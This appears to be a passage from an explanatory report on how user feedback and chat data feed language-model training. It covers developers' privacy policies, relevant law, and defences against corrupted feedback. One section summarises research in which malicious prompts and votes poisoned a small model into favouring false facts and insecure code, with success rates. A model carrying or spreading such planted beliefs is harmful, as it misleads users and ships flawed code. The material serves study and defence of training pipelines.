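Privacy settings also affect whose feedback reaches a model. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, examined 28 documents from six American developers. The table describes policies for consumer chatbots as of May 2025, except for Anthropic's, which changed that September.

| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats |
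|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, according to a notice in the chatbot | Not specified | Some or all indefinitely |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 18 months by default, three years if a person has reviewed the chat |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Some or all indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not indefinitely |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Some or all indefinitely |

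Even the companies that limit how long they store chats appeared to keep some for longer, mainly to investigate safety problems. Anthropic previously trained only on chats from users who agreed to it. In April 2026, the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* still described the newer terms. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Google users who opt out lose the convenience of continuing earlier chats.

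The policies say less about ratings, and only Anthropic's and Google's stated clearly that user feedback goes into training. But OpenAI and Meta have both disclosed training on users' reactions, so users can't assume a company doesn't train on their ratings just because its policy doesn't mention using them. Rating an answer may also change how long a company keeps the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* used rated chats for its historical analysis because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones.

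Developers differ in how they handle children's data. Anthropic does not allow users under 18, Microsoft excludes their data from training, and Google trains on data from 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in. Meta and OpenAI accept teenagers and stated no separate rule for their data, so King and colleagues conclude that the two companies probably train on teenagers' chats by default.

Businesses get better terms than consumers. Developers typically leave business customers' data out of training, and under OpenAI's policy, the company uses an organisation's data only if the organisation opts in. King and colleagues object that paying organisations get privacy by default while consumers have to ask for it. Excluding this data also skews the feedback, since a model may learn little from people who use it through an employer's account.

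King and colleagues want developers to ask consumers for permission before training on their chats. Most people never change a default setting, so their current settings are weak evidence of what they would agree to. Asking first would make consent more meaningful, but it would probably shrink the pool of feedback and tilt it further towards enthusiasts. Developers could offset some of that by weighting the feedback or by inviting a random sample of users to take part.

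Removing names doesn't fully protect the people who remain in the data. Only Microsoft's policy described removing details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. But a message about a rare illness in a small town can identify its author without a name. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw information that identified users.

### What the law requires

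The United States has no general federal privacy law, so King and colleagues judged the policies mainly against the California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest state law. The act lets companies collect personal data but requires them to disclose what they collect, where it comes from and why they want it. Californians have the right to see, correct and delete their data, to refuse its sale or sharing, and to limit the use of sensitive information. Companies may not treat them worse for using these rights.

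European law requires a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent, a contract or the company's "legitimate interest". The developers that discussed European law in their policies all relied on legitimate interest. A company can't use this basis if the processing seriously harms people's rights. European regulators rejected this basis for Clearview AI, which collected facial data without consent. That case doesn't settle whether a chatbot company may train on its own users' conversations.

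In three cases, the US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete data and the algorithms they had built with it. One case was against the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, over children's health data. Deleting the algorithms matters because deleting a chat does not remove what a model has learned from it. None of the three companies was a large developer of language models.

Law can also push companies to collect feedback. Frik and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems throughout their lifetime, including systematic collection and analysis of relevant data. Collecting user feedback is one way to do this, but there is little official guidance on how.

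### Can a few users change a model for everyone?

Some users may give dishonest feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could plant false information or bad habits in a model using only prompts and votes, without directly editing its answers or training data. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples carried malicious feedback, and the rest came from a public preference dataset.

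| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Code with a security flaw | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

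The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. With false financial news, 100 were enough to have a measurable effect, and the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback did not cancel the attack because it covered other subjects. If so, subjects that many honest users vote on may be harder to corrupt, but the experiments did not test this.

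Planting a new fact in open-ended answers was much harder. Even 2,000 malicious examples had no clear effect, and 5,000 out of 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of answers. Flawed code was easier to induce, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely. The attack on facts about the invented animal was far weaker with DPO than with KTO, reaching only 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable.

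These results are a good reason to distrust unfiltered votes, but they don't show that the attack works on a commercial chatbot, whose developer may filter feedback in ways outsiders can't see. A few hundred votes could still be a large part of the feedback on a real product, since users gave only about 1,000 hearts to a million messages from Meta's chatbot.

### Training that tolerates false feedback

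Hillel and colleagues call for defences but do not test any. One option is to limit how much any comparison can affect the model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who swaps the winner and loser in some of the pairs used for DPO. In the simplified models they analyse, a swap changes the training update by

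β × (distance between the two answers),

where the distance is between numerical summaries of the answers. It is the same whichever answer the label calls the winner, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. If the developer expects at most K false labels, the defence removes the K pairs with the greatest potential impact. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

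The defence also discards honest data. Suppose an attacker swaps 500 of 10,000 pairs, and the 500 pairs with the greatest impact have an average impact of 1.5, while every other pair has an impact of at most 0.4. Without a defence, the swaps can shift the average update by up to 500 × 1.5 / 10,000, or 0.075. Trimming the 500 highest-impact pairs limits the shift from any surviving swaps to 500 × 0.4 / 9,500, or 0.021. But by the paper's general formula, losing the trimmed pairs can also shift the update by up to 0.095. We therefore can't conclude from this worst-case limit that trimming is better than doing nothing, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

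Yang and colleagues tested these defenses on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 30% of the labels swapped. They used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker swapped the pairs with the greatest impact, trimming cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. This was the ideal case for trimming, because it removed the same pairs the attacker had chosen. In a test where both the defended and undefended models were also penalized for moving far from their starting point, trimming reduced the distance by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118, against an attacker steering the model towards a particular target. When attacks were small, the loss of honest data could outweigh the benefit.

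Another approach gives less weight to comparisons about which the learner is unsure. A false label does the most damage where few other comparisons can contradict it, as with an invented animal. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, set each comparison's weight before seeing its label, so the attacker can't influence it. They prove a limit on the total performance lost while learning. For average performance, leaving out constants and smaller terms, it grows as

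√K + C,

where K is now the number of comparisons and C the number of false labels. By this measure, 100 false labels can add as much to the limit as the ordinary cost of learning from 10,000 comparisons. False labels matter more when the developer cares about rare disasters. If the goal is to improve the worst 10% of outcomes, the second term grows tenfold and the first only about threefold. In simulations of four kinds of attack, weighting consistently reduced the losses.

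Both defences need an upper limit on the number of false labels, which a developer can only guess. Their guarantees also cover models much simpler than a chatbot. Both assume the attacker flips labels on comparisons already in the data, but in *LLM Hypnosis* the attacker also chose the prompts, so could add examples on subjects nobody else was rating.

Developers can make that harder by controlling who votes. Suppose an attacker has 100 of a product's 100,000 accounts. If every account can rate as many answers as it likes, the attacker can supply thousands of votes. If the developer instead invites 1,000 accounts at random to rate one answer each, the attacker will receive one invitation on average. Capping the number of votes per account also helps, but the developer must then keep a record of who voted, at least for a while, which loses some of the privacy gained by unlinking ratings from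 accounts.
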